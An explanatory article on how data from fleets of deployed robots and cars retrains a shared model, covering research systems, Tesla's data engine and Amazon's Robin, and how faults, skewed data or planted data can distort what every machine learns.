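# Fleet learning loops: how data from many deployed robots retrains one shared model, and what bad data can do

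## How a fleet learning loop works and where bad data can enter

In a fleet learning loop, many robots or cars send back data from their work, a central team or program retrains one shared model on the combined data, and copies of the updated model go out to every machine. The model's policy is the part that turns what a robot senses into its next action. Developers pool data because a single machine encounters few of the situations that matter. One warehouse arm might come across a crushed, glossy bag only twice a year, but a thousand such arms would produce five or six examples a day. Pooling also means that a mistake recorded on a few machines can change how all of them behave.

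### The steps of the loop

The loop begins when a robot records data as it works. On a robot arm, a camera takes an image, the policy outputs a movement, the arm carries it out, and software stores the image and the movement together. Sometimes a person takes over or corrects the robot. This is called an intervention, and the software often records the person's movements too.

A car's cameras produce far more video than a mobile connection can carry, so the car saves and sends only the stretches that meet an upload rule. A typical trigger is the driver taking over. Another is a disagreement in shadow mode, where a model runs without controlling the car and software compares its choices with the driver's. Small research fleets can do without this selection. In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 two-armed robots uploaded complete episodes, each covering one attempt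 at a task from start to finish.

A raw recording rarely contains all the information that training needs, such as the name of the object in view or whether the attempt worked, so people or programs add it as labels. The labelled data joins older data in a replay buffer, the store of past robot experience. A training program draws examples from the buffer and uses them to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

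Developers usually compare the new model with the old one on stored recordings, in simulation or on a few machines. Among other things, they check for regressions, which are things the old model did correctly and the new one does not. Then they release the new model to every machine at once, or to a small group first in a staged rollout. Some research loops update much faster. In the system of Wang and colleagues, the training program sends an updated policy to the robots every 50 training steps, and the published algorithm includes no test between training and release. Operators can intervene, but the team lists as one limitation that the method does not explicitly address execution safety.

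After release, the loop starts again, but the new policy now controls where the arm reaches and how the car drives, so it also affects the next batch of data.

Google researchers built an early version of this loop in the laboratory. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) pooled about 580,000 grasp attempts from seven robot arms picking objects out of bins. Collection took about 800 robot hours over four months, and each experiment reused data from the one before. After about 28,000 further grasps collected during training, the arms succeeded in 96% of attempts on objects that were not in the training data. *MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) trained a single network for twelve tasks, also using seven arms, and the arms loaded updated parameters during training. Although none of these arms worked for a customer, pooled storage, automatic labelling and central retraining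 were already in place.

### Copying actions and learning from outcomes

Two families of methods do most of the retraining, and they take different things from the same recordings.

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded actions. For each recorded situation o and action a, training raises π(a | o), the probability that the policy assigns to a in situation o, by lowering the average of −log π(a | o). The method treats every recorded action as correct, so developers try to train only on actions worth copying, such as expert demonstrations, human corrections and successful attempts. Failed attempts, such as one that breaks a cup, are of no direct use.

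Reinforcement learning favours actions that led to reward, a number that scores the outcome. In *QT-Opt*, the reward was 1 if the gripper held an object above a certain height at the end of the attempt and 0 otherwise, with a penalty of 0.05 for each step to encourage speed. The program learned a Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. Training moves Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′), where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, V(s′) is its estimated value, and γ discounts later rewards. The robot then picks the action with the highest Q.

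Because the method learns from outcomes, failures are useful to it. In *MT-Opt*, Kalashnikov and colleagues trained a policy to lift a toy sausage on 12,000 successful and 4,600 failed attempts, and it succeeded 3% of the time. Their full system had the same successes plus a large number of failures from other tasks, and reached 39%. (It also learned eleven other tasks at once, so the extra failures may not account for the whole gain.)

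*Collective Experience Learning*, the method of *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), is a mixed design. It copies actions only from successful episodes but uses the failed ones to decide which successes to train on more often.

The training method affects which errors do damage. In imitation learning, the policy learns to repeat wrong actions in the data. Reinforcement learning depends heavily on the outcome label. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov and colleagues labelled grasps by comparing pictures of the bin from before and after the arm dropped whatever it held. When they reviewed 28 recorded failures of their best model, 3 were actually successes, probably with objects too small for the comparison to detect. The model still trained well, so a little noise of this kind is tolerable. Wrong actions in the data also hurt reinforcement learning, because the reward is then assigned to a movement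 the robot never made.

### Three kinds of bad data

Some bad data comes from faults, such as a slipped sensor, a clock running late, or a labelling program that mislabels shadows. An adversary may also plant bad data, which is called data poisoning. Other data is accurate but unrepresentative because it comes from places, users or conditions that don't match those in which the fleet works, a mismatch called skew.

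The boundaries between these causes are a little blurry. A tired operator's clumsy correction may be an accurate record of a poor action, and it seems most natural to count it as a fault. Official guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the US National Security Agency and other bodies instead names the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift as the three main areas of risk. Sorting by cause is more useful for a fleet because the cause largely determines which check could work.

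The table gives plausible ways in for each kind. They are inferences from how the loop works, not a list of incidents.

| Step | Fault | Adversary | Accurate but unrepresentative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting and recording | Software stores a movement with the wrong image | Someone stages a scene, or steers a robot badly on purpose | Most machines work at a few similar sites |
| Selecting for upload | A broken sensor sets off the upload rule all day | A hijacked machine sends invented recordings | Drivers who rarely take over send almost nothing |
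| Labelling | A program mistakes failures for successes | An intruder or a bribed worker changes labels | Labellers skip the confusing cases |
| Retraining | A copying error enters some files twice | An intruder edits the stored data | Large sites outweigh small ones |

Faults at the recording step can be hard to notice. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a case in which a robot's control program crashes while a distant server is still computing the next movement. A replacement program starts, takes a new image, and then receives the movement computed for the old one. If the software stored the new image with that movement, no error would appear, and training "would silently learn from inconsistent pairs". The system prevents this by tagging images and movements with the identity of the program they belong to and discarding any that do not match. The precaution was worthwhile because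 interruptions were routine, with a local fault every 22 minutes on average in a run with 96 robots.

A labelling fault can affect more data than a sensor fault, and replacing a robot won't fix it, because one labelling program often serves the whole fleet. *MT-Opt* used a single network to judge success at all twelve tasks. On recordings from a robot left out of that network's training, it missed 10% of the real successes at placing an object in the top-left part of a plate. For lifting the toy milk, its false-positive rate on outcomes from other tasks was 9%. The labels were also used to choose which recordings to train each task on, and Kalashnikov and colleagues warn that such errors would give each task misleading examples.

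Unlike faulty data, planted data is chosen to get past the checks. An attacker might use it to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen cue is present, and tests that never include the cue will miss it. The attacker may not need to break into anything, because they can stage a scene and let a healthy robot make a genuine recording of it.

Skew is the hardest of the three to find by inspecting records, since every record is true. *QT-Opt* isolates its effect in a simulated experiment that used the same amount of data in each training run, none of it corrupt. The grasping data came from two policies that each succeeded about 30% of the time. One was a script that lowered the gripper, closed it and lifted, so its data covered a narrow range of movements. The other was a half-trained policy that made many more poor choices. Training on 300,000 steps from the script gave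 a success rate of 20%, and 300,000 steps from the half-trained policy gave 37%. Training on 150,000 steps from each gave 86%.

*MT-Opt* had a related problem with its real robot arms, whose data contained far more attempts at lifting any object than at lifting one particular object. One network trained on this unadjusted data reached 94% success on its best task but averaged only 18% on the six tasks with the least data, a problem that someone checking only the best task would have missed. Sharing recordings between similar tasks and giving each task equal weight raised that average to 50%.

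### How much a few machines can matter

Training lowers the model's average error over all the examples it has. With the examples grouped by the site they came from, that average is

L(θ) = Σ p_k L_k(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L_k(θ) is the model's average error on the examples from site k, and p_k is site k's share of all the examples. The sum runs over all sites, and a site can be a single robot. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) uses this form for phones that train a common model without uploading their data. It also holds for uploaded data, because it is the ordinary average error over all examples, grouped by site.

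Each site influences the model in proportion to how much data it sends. Suppose one site supplies 30% of the examples and another 0.1%. Reducing the error at the large site lowers the total error 300 times as much as an equal reduction at the small one. If the two sites need different behaviour and the model cannot tell them apart, it will mostly learn the behaviour the large site needs. McMahan and colleagues expected this kind of imbalance among phone users, because some use an app much more than others. They also expected that no single user's data would represent the whole population.

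Even a few faulty machines may do more than a little harm, as an invented example shows.

Suppose ten robots in a fleet of 1,000 record a wrong action. For a common situation, such as a box lying flat in the middle of a bin, the fleet has 1,000,000 examples, and the 10,000 from the faulty robots are wrong. A model that reproduces the recorded frequencies will err about 1% of the time. For a rare situation, such as a box wedged upright against the wall of the bin, the fleet has 40 examples, and 30 come from the faulty robots, so the same model will err 75% of the time.

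A contributor's share of the fleet does not measure its influence. The ten robots make up 1% of the fleet and supply about 1% of the data, so their combined weight in the formula is about 0.01. But their weight is 0.75 when the sum includes only the wedged boxes, and that weight determines what the robots do when a box is wedged.

The lopsided count could arise without much bad luck. The ten robots might all be at the only site with deep bins, or the fault that corrupts their recordings might also make them wedge boxes.

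The 75% figure depends on the model reproducing the frequencies of the recorded actions. A model that always picks the most frequent action would make no errors with flat boxes and would get every wedged box wrong. One that averages numerical movements would send the gripper three quarters of the way from the right position to the wrong one. Real networks also apply what they learn in one situation to similar ones, so a million good examples with flat boxes might partly correct the wedged case. The 40 wedged examples might also be too few to have any effect. The example illustrates a possible outcome and is not a forecast for a particular fleet.

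A test on 10,000 examples drawn at random from the pooled data would probably miss this problem. Such a test contains 0.4 wedged boxes on average, and about two tests in three contain none. If a wedged box does appear, there is a three in four chance that its stored answer is wrong, and then a model would have to make the same mistake to be marked correct. To find the problem, developers would need independently checked examples, with results broken down by situation.

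Developers also change the weights p_k frequently, often for good reasons. *MT-Opt* gave each task equal weight, and notes that this can mean drawing scarce examples drastically more often than others. In the invented fleet, correcting the skew by giving flat and wedged boxes half the training draws each would make every wedged example count 25,000 times as much as a flat one. The ten faulty robots would then supply 38% of what the model trains on, up from 1%.

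Something similar to the wedged-box case has happened with real data, though in a shared research collection rather than a working fleet. *OpenVLA* (2024) presents a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Its training mix combined 27 robot datasets, with a 13.3% weight on one called BridgeData V2. Every demonstration in BridgeData V2 began with a recorded movement of zero. This affected only one step per demonstration, but it left the dataset with no correct example of how to start. Models trained on the raw data often output zero and froze, probably because a robot that does not move gets nearly the same camera image again, so the model repeats the same output.

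Dropping the first step of every demonstration stopped most of the freezing. RT-2-X, a proprietary model trained on the uncorrected data, froze in the same way. The *OpenVLA* team could not retrain it, so they used its second most likely movement at every step, a workaround RT-2-X's developers had already used.

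## Tesla's data engine

Tesla has used data from customers' cars to improve its driving software for about a decade. At an event for its Autopilot driver-assistance system in October 2015, chief executive Elon Musk told reporters, "When one car learns something, they all learn it," Fortune reported in *How Tesla Autopilot Learns* (2015). The learning happens on Tesla's own computers, in a process the company came to call its data engine.

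### The radar whitelist of 2016

A year later, in *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016), Tesla described one small loop in unusual detail. It wanted to let radar trigger the brakes without confirmation from the camera, but radar produces many false alarms. Metal reflects radar like a mirror, so a soda can with its hollow end towards the car can look like a large obstacle. Bridges and overhead signs are harder still, because they often appear to lie directly in the car's path where the road dips or rises, and neither the map nor the GPS height is accurate enough to show that the car will pass underneath.

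Tesla's solution was to check what other drivers had done at the same spot. At first, the cars would only note the positions of signs, bridges and other stationary objects. Each car's computer would work out when it would have braked, compare that with what the driver did, and upload the result. If "several cars" drove safely past an object, with Autopilot on or off, Tesla would add its location to a whitelist. Once the data showed that false alarms would be rare, the cars would start braking gently on radar alone. They would brake at full strength only when a collision was about 99.99% certain.

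Every car receives the whitelist and every car's data can change it, so it has the same role as a trained model, though it isn't one. An entry stops the cars from braking for a radar reflection at a particular place. The following account of how that could go wrong is inferred from Tesla's description and is not a reported incident.

If a lorry breaks down beneath a whitelisted sign and the software matches reflections to entries by rough position alone, it could attribute the lorry's reflection to the sign. The radar would then not trigger the brakes, though the camera still might. An outdated entry could cause the same kind of harm, for example if workers replaced a high sign with scaffolding that hung lower. Even accurate data could produce a false entry. If several drivers steer safely around a skip that is blocking half a lane, the skip could end up on the whitelist, and the radar would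 not trigger the brakes for a later driver who isn't looking.

Tesla did not say how many cars counted as "several", whether they had to have different owners, or how an entry would expire. If four cars were enough, one faulty car would supply a quarter of the evidence about an object, even in a fleet of 100,000. On a busy motorway, later traffic could correct the mistake if the software kept counting after it had made the entry. On a quiet road, there might be little later traffic to correct it. A wrong entry would at least affect only one place, whereas an error in a trained network can show up anywhere that looks similar.

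The whitelist does not seem to have solved the problem. *Tesla Vision*, a set of notes on a 2021 talk by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, says false slowdowns at bridges were very common in the older software. It gives false emergency braking as the main reason Tesla abandoned radar, which the company had by then removed from new cars.

### From shadow mode to a new model

The silent comparison in the whitelist was an early use of shadow mode, which Tesla extended to other features. In a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International in February 2018, Tesla wrote that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were testing features this way. Tesla compared the features' output with the existing Autopilot's output and the drivers' actions.

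One upload rule relies on these comparisons. When an owner driving manually does something the software would not have done, the car records it as possible training data, according to computer scientist Dave Touretzky's *notes from Tesla's AI Day* (2022).

When the driver and the software disagree, either could be wrong. The rule would save a clip of a driver braking for a pedestrian the software had missed, but also one of a driver swerving while reading a phone. The saved clips will therefore tend to mix the software's mistakes with the drivers' mistakes, and a person or a program has to separate them later.

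Other upload rules select a particular kind of scene. At Tesla's investor event in April 2019, Karpathy gave the example of a bicycle mounted on the back of a car. The network had reported the car and the bicycle as two objects. That was correct in a sense, but the planning software would then have to allow for a bicycle that might ride off on its own. Karpathy's team used a few such images to find similar ones from the fleet. People labelled the car and bicycle in those images as a single car, and the retrained network did better.

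The team did something similar for stop signs half hidden by branches or other objects. According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Tesla trained a detector on the examples it already had, then sent it to the fleet to collect similar images. The fleet returned tens of thousands.

A patent application that names Karpathy as sole inventor describes how a car can do this kind of search cheaply. Electrek's *Tesla files patent for sourcing self-driving training data from its fleet* quotes the method. The car is already running a neural network on its camera images, and partway through, the network has turned each image into a list of numbers. A small extra program, the trigger classifier, reads those numbers and gives the image a score, which helps determine whether the car transmits it. In the simplest version one could build, the score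 would be

s = w · h + b

where h is the list of numbers from the network, and w and b are a set of weights and a constant learned from a few examples of the wanted scene. The car would upload the clip if s passed a threshold. The large network does most of the work anyway, so the search adds little computation.

The classifier can only find scenes that the existing network already represents differently from the rest. If the network produces almost the same numbers for a bicycle on a rack and a bicycle ridden close behind a car, no choice of w will separate them well. Scenes the classifier misses never reach Tesla, and they generate no error message.

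By 2021 Tesla was labelling uploaded data using human annotators, radar readings and very large neural networks that were too slow to run in a car, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR '21*. CleanTechnica's *How Tesla's Autopilot Team Refines An Unfathomable Amount Of Data* (2021) adds that a further algorithm turned the networks' intermediate results into the final labels. Some labels take little effort because later frames in a clip show what happened next. If a car in the next lane eventually moves across, a program can label it in the earlier frames as about to cut in.

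If the radar used for labeling repeatedly made the same mistake and nobody corrected the labels, the camera network would learn that mistake and could repeat it in a car without radar. This is an inference. Karpathy reported that the camera-only system was more accurate than the one that combined both sensors.

Tesla then retrained the network, ran the new version in shadow mode, looked for wrong predictions, adjusted the upload rules and collected more examples. It also turned wrong predictions into tests for later versions. Dynamically Typed reports that the fleet was running 221 hand-written upload rules, and that the dataset for the first camera-only release went through the shadow-mode loop seven times. The final dataset had a million ten-second clips containing six billion labelled objects.

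### How an upload rule can magnify one faulty car

Upload rules are meant to make rare scenes common in the training data, but they can do the same for a rare fault.

Suppose a million cars each record 1,000 clips in a month, and one clip in a million contains the wanted scene. The fleet would then record a billion clips, 1,000 of them wanted. If the rule catches half of those and wrongly flags one in a million of the rest, Tesla would receive about 500 useful clips and 1,000 useless ones, which is a very good result for a search through a billion.

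Now suppose one car has a cracked camera cover that triggers the rule on every clip. It sends 1,000 clips, which is 40% of the 2,500 Tesla now receives, even though it recorded only one millionth of the fleet's driving. People who check the clips before training will probably notice the crack quickly, but if a program labels the clips, a person may never see them.

Limiting how many clips each car can contribute would remove most of the problem. Tesla probably has such a limit, given the cost of mobile data, but it has not published one. A limit would be less effective against a fault shared by many cars, such as a bad batch of cameras.

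### Learning to copy good driving

The example of the bicycle on the rack comes from an older design, in which one part of the software identified objects and another decided how to drive around them. Tesla has since replaced this with a single network. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, explained in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), a talk at the computer-vision conference ICCV, that the network takes in raw video and other sensor data and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands.

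Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, part of its 2026 case for European approval, describes a network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". This is imitation learning, with the driver's steering and pedal movements as the recorded actions. Tesla had earlier used imitation learning for part of the driving task. At the 2019 investor event, Musk said the software could predict the path of a road around a corner it could not yet see, and CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019) attributed this to learning from ordinary human drivers.

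Elluswamy's main argument for the change is that many driving decisions are value judgements that nobody knows how to write as code. One example was a large puddle on a two-way road. Drivers should normally stay out of the oncoming lane, but most would use it to avoid the puddle if they could see it was empty. A programmer would have to assign numbers to the unpleasantness of the puddle and the risk of the oncoming lane, then do the same for thousands of other situations, whereas a network can learn these trade-offs from how people drive.

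The new design also removes much of the object labelling. Nobody has to decide whether a bicycle on a rack is one object or two, because the network can copy drivers who kept a normal distance behind it. Tesla can still train the network to output objects, traffic lights and road edges. Elluswamy described these outputs as useful for finding faults and for learning to drive, but the car doesn't need them to steer.

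What remains is the choice of whose driving to copy. In a June 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy remarked that some human drivers "do horrible things for no good reason, maybe for fun". Tesla has to keep those drivers out of the examples for imitation. In its simplest form, training with a selection rule means minimising

Σ gᵢ · (−log π(aᵢ | oᵢ))

This is the ordinary formula for imitation learning, summed over the recorded moments, with an added term gᵢ that is 1 if the selection rule accepts the clip and 0 if it does not. A mistake in that rule affects every clip it is applied to, whereas a labeller's mistake under the older design affected one object in one clip.

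A seemingly reasonable rule for choosing training clips, such as preferring smooth driving, can teach a network the wrong response to a hazard. Suppose Tesla has 1,000 clips in which a ball rolls into the road. The driver brakes hard in 900 of them and slows only a little in the other 100. If the rule rejects 95% of the hard-braking clips and 5% of the gentle ones, 45 clips of hard braking and 95 of gentle slowing remain. The share of clips showing hard braking falls from 90% to 32%, even though every remaining clip is an unaltered recording of a real driver who had no accident. A network that copied the most common response would learn to slow only a little when a ball rolls into the road.

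Other plausible rules would fail in other ways. Accepting any clip without a collision would let speeding and rolling through stop signs into the training data. Treating every driver takeover as a correction would let in impatience, because people sometimes take over from a car that is driving well but slowly. All of these rules are hypothetical, as Tesla has not published how it identifies high-quality driving. The company presumably uses something more sophisticated than a single threshold. It can reduce the first problem by making an exception for emergencies, but only if someone anticipates the need for one.

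Checking whether the network predicts what the driver did in held-back clips would not catch this fault if those clips had gone through the same selection rule, because coasting would then be the right answer in 68% of them. Elluswamy also said that a network trained on a lot of driver data can look "amazing" on recordings and still drive badly. This is probably partly because a recording stays the same whatever the network outputs, while on the road a small steering error changes what the cameras record next.

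Tesla therefore also tests in a simulator, a second neural network that generates video for all eight cameras in response to the driving network's commands. Engineers can replay an old failure with new software, or make a car in an ordinary scene cut across the road. The simulator can learn from bad driving as well as good, because it only has to predict what happens after an action. Tesla can also use it for reinforcement learning, for example with a penalty for collisions. That ought to correct some of what the driving network learned from a bad selection rule, including the coasting.

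But Elluswamy also noted that the simulator trains on the same dataset as the driving network. If an upload rule never collected balls rolling into roads, neither network would have trained on any. The simulator might then be unable to generate a realistic example, in which case testing in it would reveal little about the gap. This is an inference from the design. Tesla's other tests, including those on closed tracks and by engineering drivers on public roads, seem more likely to find situations missing from the fleet data.

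### What Tesla collects and what it has not disclosed

Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* gives owners the clearest account of this data collection. Fleet Learning, as the company calls it, is opt-in, and owners can change the setting on the car's screen. The video clips may be several megabytes each, and Tesla collects them "only in limited scenarios". The car may generate Autopilot and diagnostic data continuously, but some data stays on the car, some goes to Tesla's servers, and some is kept in both places.

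Tesla's 2021 training set occupied 1.5 petabytes, or about 1.5 gigabytes per ten-second clip, which is hundreds of times the other figure of several megabytes per clip. Tesla may compress the video for upload and store it in a less compressed form for training, or the two figures may cover different kinds of clip.

Tesla warns in the same document that low battery power or a poor connection can limit what a car records and sends, and that the data may not capture an entire event. This mildly skews the training set, because cars that are often out of range will contribute less. Owners who decline to share contribute no Fleet Learning clips, although the software they receive is trained on other owners' clips.

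A bigger gap is that Tesla describes no checks in the disclosure on data coming in from its cars. It does say that it may verify the identity of someone who asks for a copy of their data, and that it can cut off a recipient who misuses data. Outsiders cannot tell whether Tesla verifies that a clip came from an unmodified car, compares a car's uploads with those of its neighbours, or removes past clips after finding a fault. The company may well do all three. Its silence is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because publishing the details could help an attacker.

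Tesla has also not published how many owners opt in, how large the current training set is, or how much weight it gives each country or type of road. In the *Article 39* dashboard, Tesla acknowledges that it cannot currently break down its fleet-wide telemetry by weather, traffic density or time of day, so its published mileage totals are not enough to determine whether, for instance, snowy nights are well covered. This limit applies to the data behind its safety statistics and may not apply to the training clips.

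### Do more miles make a better model?

Tesla (2025) told investors that training on data from "our global fleet of millions of vehicles" lets it continually improve safety. Teslarati, a news site that admires the company, went further. It reported that owners had driven 8.4 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) by early 2026 and wrote that "Every mile feeds its neural networks".

This is not literally true. The million clips in the 2021 dataset total about 2,800 hours of video, or 116 days. The fleet had about a million cars at the time, so the dataset averaged ten seconds per car. In the 2025 talk, Elluswamy described reducing 500 years of driving, more than Tesla could ever store, to "the essential amount". A random sample would be mostly what he called "boring highway driving" and of little use even for testing.

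The 8.4 billion figure also counts miles that are less useful for imitation, because the software was driving and a network that copies its own output learns nothing new. Those miles are useful for finding failures, especially when a driver takes over, but the rare scenes that Elluswamy showed as training examples came from people driving manually. Manual miles are also far more numerous. Owners drove 4.25 billion miles with the system on in 2025, by Teslarati's count, while manual driving in cars with active safety features totaled about 25 billion miles in North America alone, according to Tesla's European filing.

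There is a better version of the claim, which is that a large fleet encounters more rare events. If an event happens r times per mile, the fleet drives M miles, and the upload rules catch a fraction u of the events, Tesla can expect to collect

N = M · r · u

examples. For something that happens once in 100 million miles, a billion miles would give ten occurrences, and a rule that catches 30% of them would give three clips. A small test fleet would probably have none. This is a real advantage, and it is hard to see how a company could get such clips by staging them, as Elluswamy pointed out.

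The formula also shows the limits of a larger fleet's advantage. Doubling the miles raises N no more than doubling u does, and if no rule recognises the event, u is zero and the miles don't help. N also doesn't measure the quality of the clips. Three clips of drivers handling the event badly could be worse than none, and more miles would multiply the bad clips along with the good ones. If a selection rule has the same flaw as the smoothness rule, a bigger fleet will only supply more examples of coasting.

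Tesla's experience in China suggests that varied examples from elsewhere can replace a lot of local driving data. Elluswamy said that the first version shipped there had "literally zero China data", and he showed video of the software reversing along a narrow mountain road to let another car pass. But the videos were chosen for a talk, and they don't show how often the same software failed on similar roads.

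## Warehouse picking robots that pool data across sites

A warehouse arm's attempts are easier to judge than driving, where Tesla has to decide whose driving is worth copying. A few seconds after each attempt, a camera can usually show whether the package is in the right place. The arm's owner can therefore label millions of attempts from many sites with little effort and train one model on them.

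The best-documented example is Robin, a robot arm that Amazon uses to sort packages. Robin lifts packages one at a time from a pile on a conveyor belt and puts them on small mobile robots, which carry them to their drop-off points.

### How Robin chooses what to pick

Robin's gripper has eight suction cups, which the software can switch on separately. A pick consists of a point on a package, an orientation for the gripper and a set of cups to use, so even one package offers many possible picks. The software doesn't have time to check them all for collisions, so the order in which it considers them matters.

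Amazon first set this order with handwritten rules, such as starting with packages that have nothing on top of them and preferring picks near a package's centre. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes the model that took over much of the ordering.

A neural network first outlines the packages in the camera image and identifies their material. Other software then describes each candidate pick with a list of features. These include the package's height, how flat its surface is, how many suction cups would be active, how squarely they would meet the surface, and which neighbouring packages lie higher or lower. The predictor turns the list into a probability:

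p = F(φ(x, a))

Here x is the scene, a is the candidate pick, φ(x, a) is the list of features, and p is the estimated probability that the arm will hold and deliver the package. Each package gets the score of its best pick. In the version that relied most on the predictor, the software sorted the packages, and the picks within each package, by score and carried out the first pick that passed the collision and reach checks.

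The predictor F is simpler than a neural network. It averages the output of five collections of decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features. F runs quickly, and engineers can see which features influence it. Amazon trained it on 394,872 picks from hundreds of work cells with varying arms and grippers. About 15% of the picks were failures, a higher share than in normal operation, because a random sample would have contained too few failures.

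In a comparison of about 180,000 production picks, adding the predictor to the handwritten rules cut the failure rate from 5.0% to 3.8%. A larger test compared six ranking methods, with about 1.16 million picks each. Ranking picks by the best handwritten rules gave a success rate of 92.3%, and ranking them all by predicted success raised it to 93.7%. Later in 2023, Li, Keipour and colleagues reported in *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* that the fleet handled up to 6 million packages a day and had handled over 2 billion in total. At that volume, a gain of one percentage point would mean 60,000 fewer failed picks a day.

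Retraining on recent picks also seemed to help. Li and colleagues measured the probability that a model would score a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses. On ordinary picks near the centre of a package, this probability was 0.725 for a model trained on older data and 0.755 for one trained on newer data. But the newer dataset was about 70% larger, and the newer model had no advantage on picks further from the centre, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from fresher data.

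### A second model that adjusts the pick

The 2023 predictor could only choose among picks that other software proposed. In *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of predictor to improve the proposals themselves. Given an initial pick a in scene s, they wanted the nearby pick with the highest predicted chance of success:

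a* = argmax F(φ(s, a′)), over all a′ in N(a)

where N(a) is the set of picks close to a.

The team trained a second model to suggest which way to move, rather than search this set every time. They took 1,000 real picks from test work cells, shifted and rotated each one at random about 28 times, and scored the versions with F. Each training example gave the movement from a lower-scoring version to a higher-scoring one. The team kept a fifth of the 27,977 examples for testing.

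The second model has three parts, all built from decision trees. The first predicts how far to shift the gripper in one direction, the second uses that prediction to predict the shift in the other direction, and the third uses both to predict the rotation. On the held-back examples, the typical error was about 2.5 cm in each direction and 17 degrees in rotation, slightly better than a small neural network's. The software can apply the correction several times. In one published example, three rounds moved the suction cups away from a label they might have torn off. In another, the correction made room for a third cup where the original pick had used two.

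The team then ran a trial with a million picks in each group, using test cells that resembled Amazon's production cells. The control group used handwritten proposals and a learned ranker similar to the 2023 one, and the other group added the corrections. Missed picks, in which the package failed to reach the mobile robot, fell from 2.23% to 1.80%, a 19% relative reduction. With groups this large, chance would normally explain a gap of only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

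The corrections did not make it easier to find a pick that the arm could reach without a collision. They also slightly increased the share of picks that lifted two or more packages at once, from 0.84% to 0.89%. Per million picks, there were about 4,300 fewer missed picks and 500 more multiple picks. Li and colleagues suspect that a better grip makes it easier to lift a neighbouring package too. Amazon had trained F to predict missed picks, so its score didn't penalise multiple picks.

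The second model learned from F's scores rather than from what happened to the packages, so it can inherit F's mistakes. If F overrates picks near the edge of a box, the second model will learn to move picks towards the edge, even those that started in a sensible place. The trial suggests that such errors were small compared with the gains, at least in the test cells. In a working fleet, they would also cause failures, which would go into the training data and help to correct F, although scores that are too low are harder to correct.

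### Picks the fleet stops trying

Robin records an outcome only for the pick it tries. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar and colleagues, 2025), which covers a similar Amazon system for individual items, describes this as a limitation of learning in a live warehouse, where a robot can attempt only one or a few picks per scene. If the model scores a good pick too low, the robot chooses another, and the fleet collects no evidence that the score was wrong.

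Suppose robots can pick up a padded envelope by its centre, which works 90% of the time, or near its corner, which works 96% of the time. The fleet has 1,000 records of centre picks, of which 900 succeeded. It has only ten records of corner picks, and four failed because the robot had a worn suction cup. A model that scores picks by their recorded success rate will give the centre 90% and the corner 60%, so every robot will use the centre. After a million more envelopes, the fleet will have failed 60,000 more times than if it had picked near the corner, and the corner's score will still be based on the same ten records.

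The opposite mistake corrects itself quickly. If the corner really worked only 60% of the time but the first ten attempts had all succeeded by luck, the robots would start using it and often fail. After about four more attempts, its recorded success rate would typically fall below 90%, and an updated model would choose the centre again. But if the model is updated monthly, the robots could keep using the corner, and often failing, for a month before that happens.

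An unfairly low score does more damage when sites share one model, because every site stops using the corner at the same time. If each site trained its own model, some would probably have better luck with the corner and keep using it.

The usual remedy is to try some lower-ranked picks on purpose. If the robots used the corner for 1% of envelopes, they would make 50 corner picks in the next 5,000 envelopes, and about 48 would succeed. That would bring the corner's record to 54 out of 60, level with the centre, and further attempts would put it ahead. If the corner really worked only 60% of the time, the same policy would cause three extra failures per 1,000 envelopes, compared with 60 from always using the centre when the corner is better.

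Amazon's experiments show that this kind of data can be valuable. Li and colleagues replaced about 41,000 of their 395,000 training picks with picks from more random positions on the package. On ordinary centre picks, the new predictor scored 0.758 on the measure described above, compared with 0.755 for the old one. On randomly placed picks, it scored 0.848, compared with 0.802. A test limited to the robots' usual choices would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

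Wang, van Baar and colleagues had 275,000 ordinary training examples and only 8,461 from randomly selected picks, many of them on partly covered items. They tested the models on separate random picks. Training on the small random set gave a score of 0.863, about the same as the 0.859 from the ordinary set, which was more than 30 times larger. Using both gave 0.881. All three models had already learned to interpret warehouse images from 343,000 ordinary scenes, so the 0.863 score did not come from the small set alone.

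Random picks fail more often. In Amazon's six-way test, the handwritten rules succeeded 92.3% of the time with centre picks and 90.6% with more random positions. If Robin used the more random positions for 1% of 6 million daily picks, about 1,000 more picks would fail each day. Many failures only require another attempt, but Wang, van Baar and colleagues point out that in others the robot damages the item or drops it on the floor, where a person may have to remove it.

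Robin already makes some lower-ranked picks without any special policy, because its first choice is sometimes blocked. Records of these picks help, but they come disproportionately from crowded scenes, where a pick may be harder than usual. A model that doesn't fully account for the crowding would score these picks too low.

### How a fault at one site could spread

Li and colleagues found that hardware problems, including malfunctioning suction cups like the worn one in the example, caused a sizeable portion of the 2023 predictor's mistakes. The predictor's features describe the package and the pick but not the condition of the cups, so training can wrongly associate these failures with certain packages or positions.

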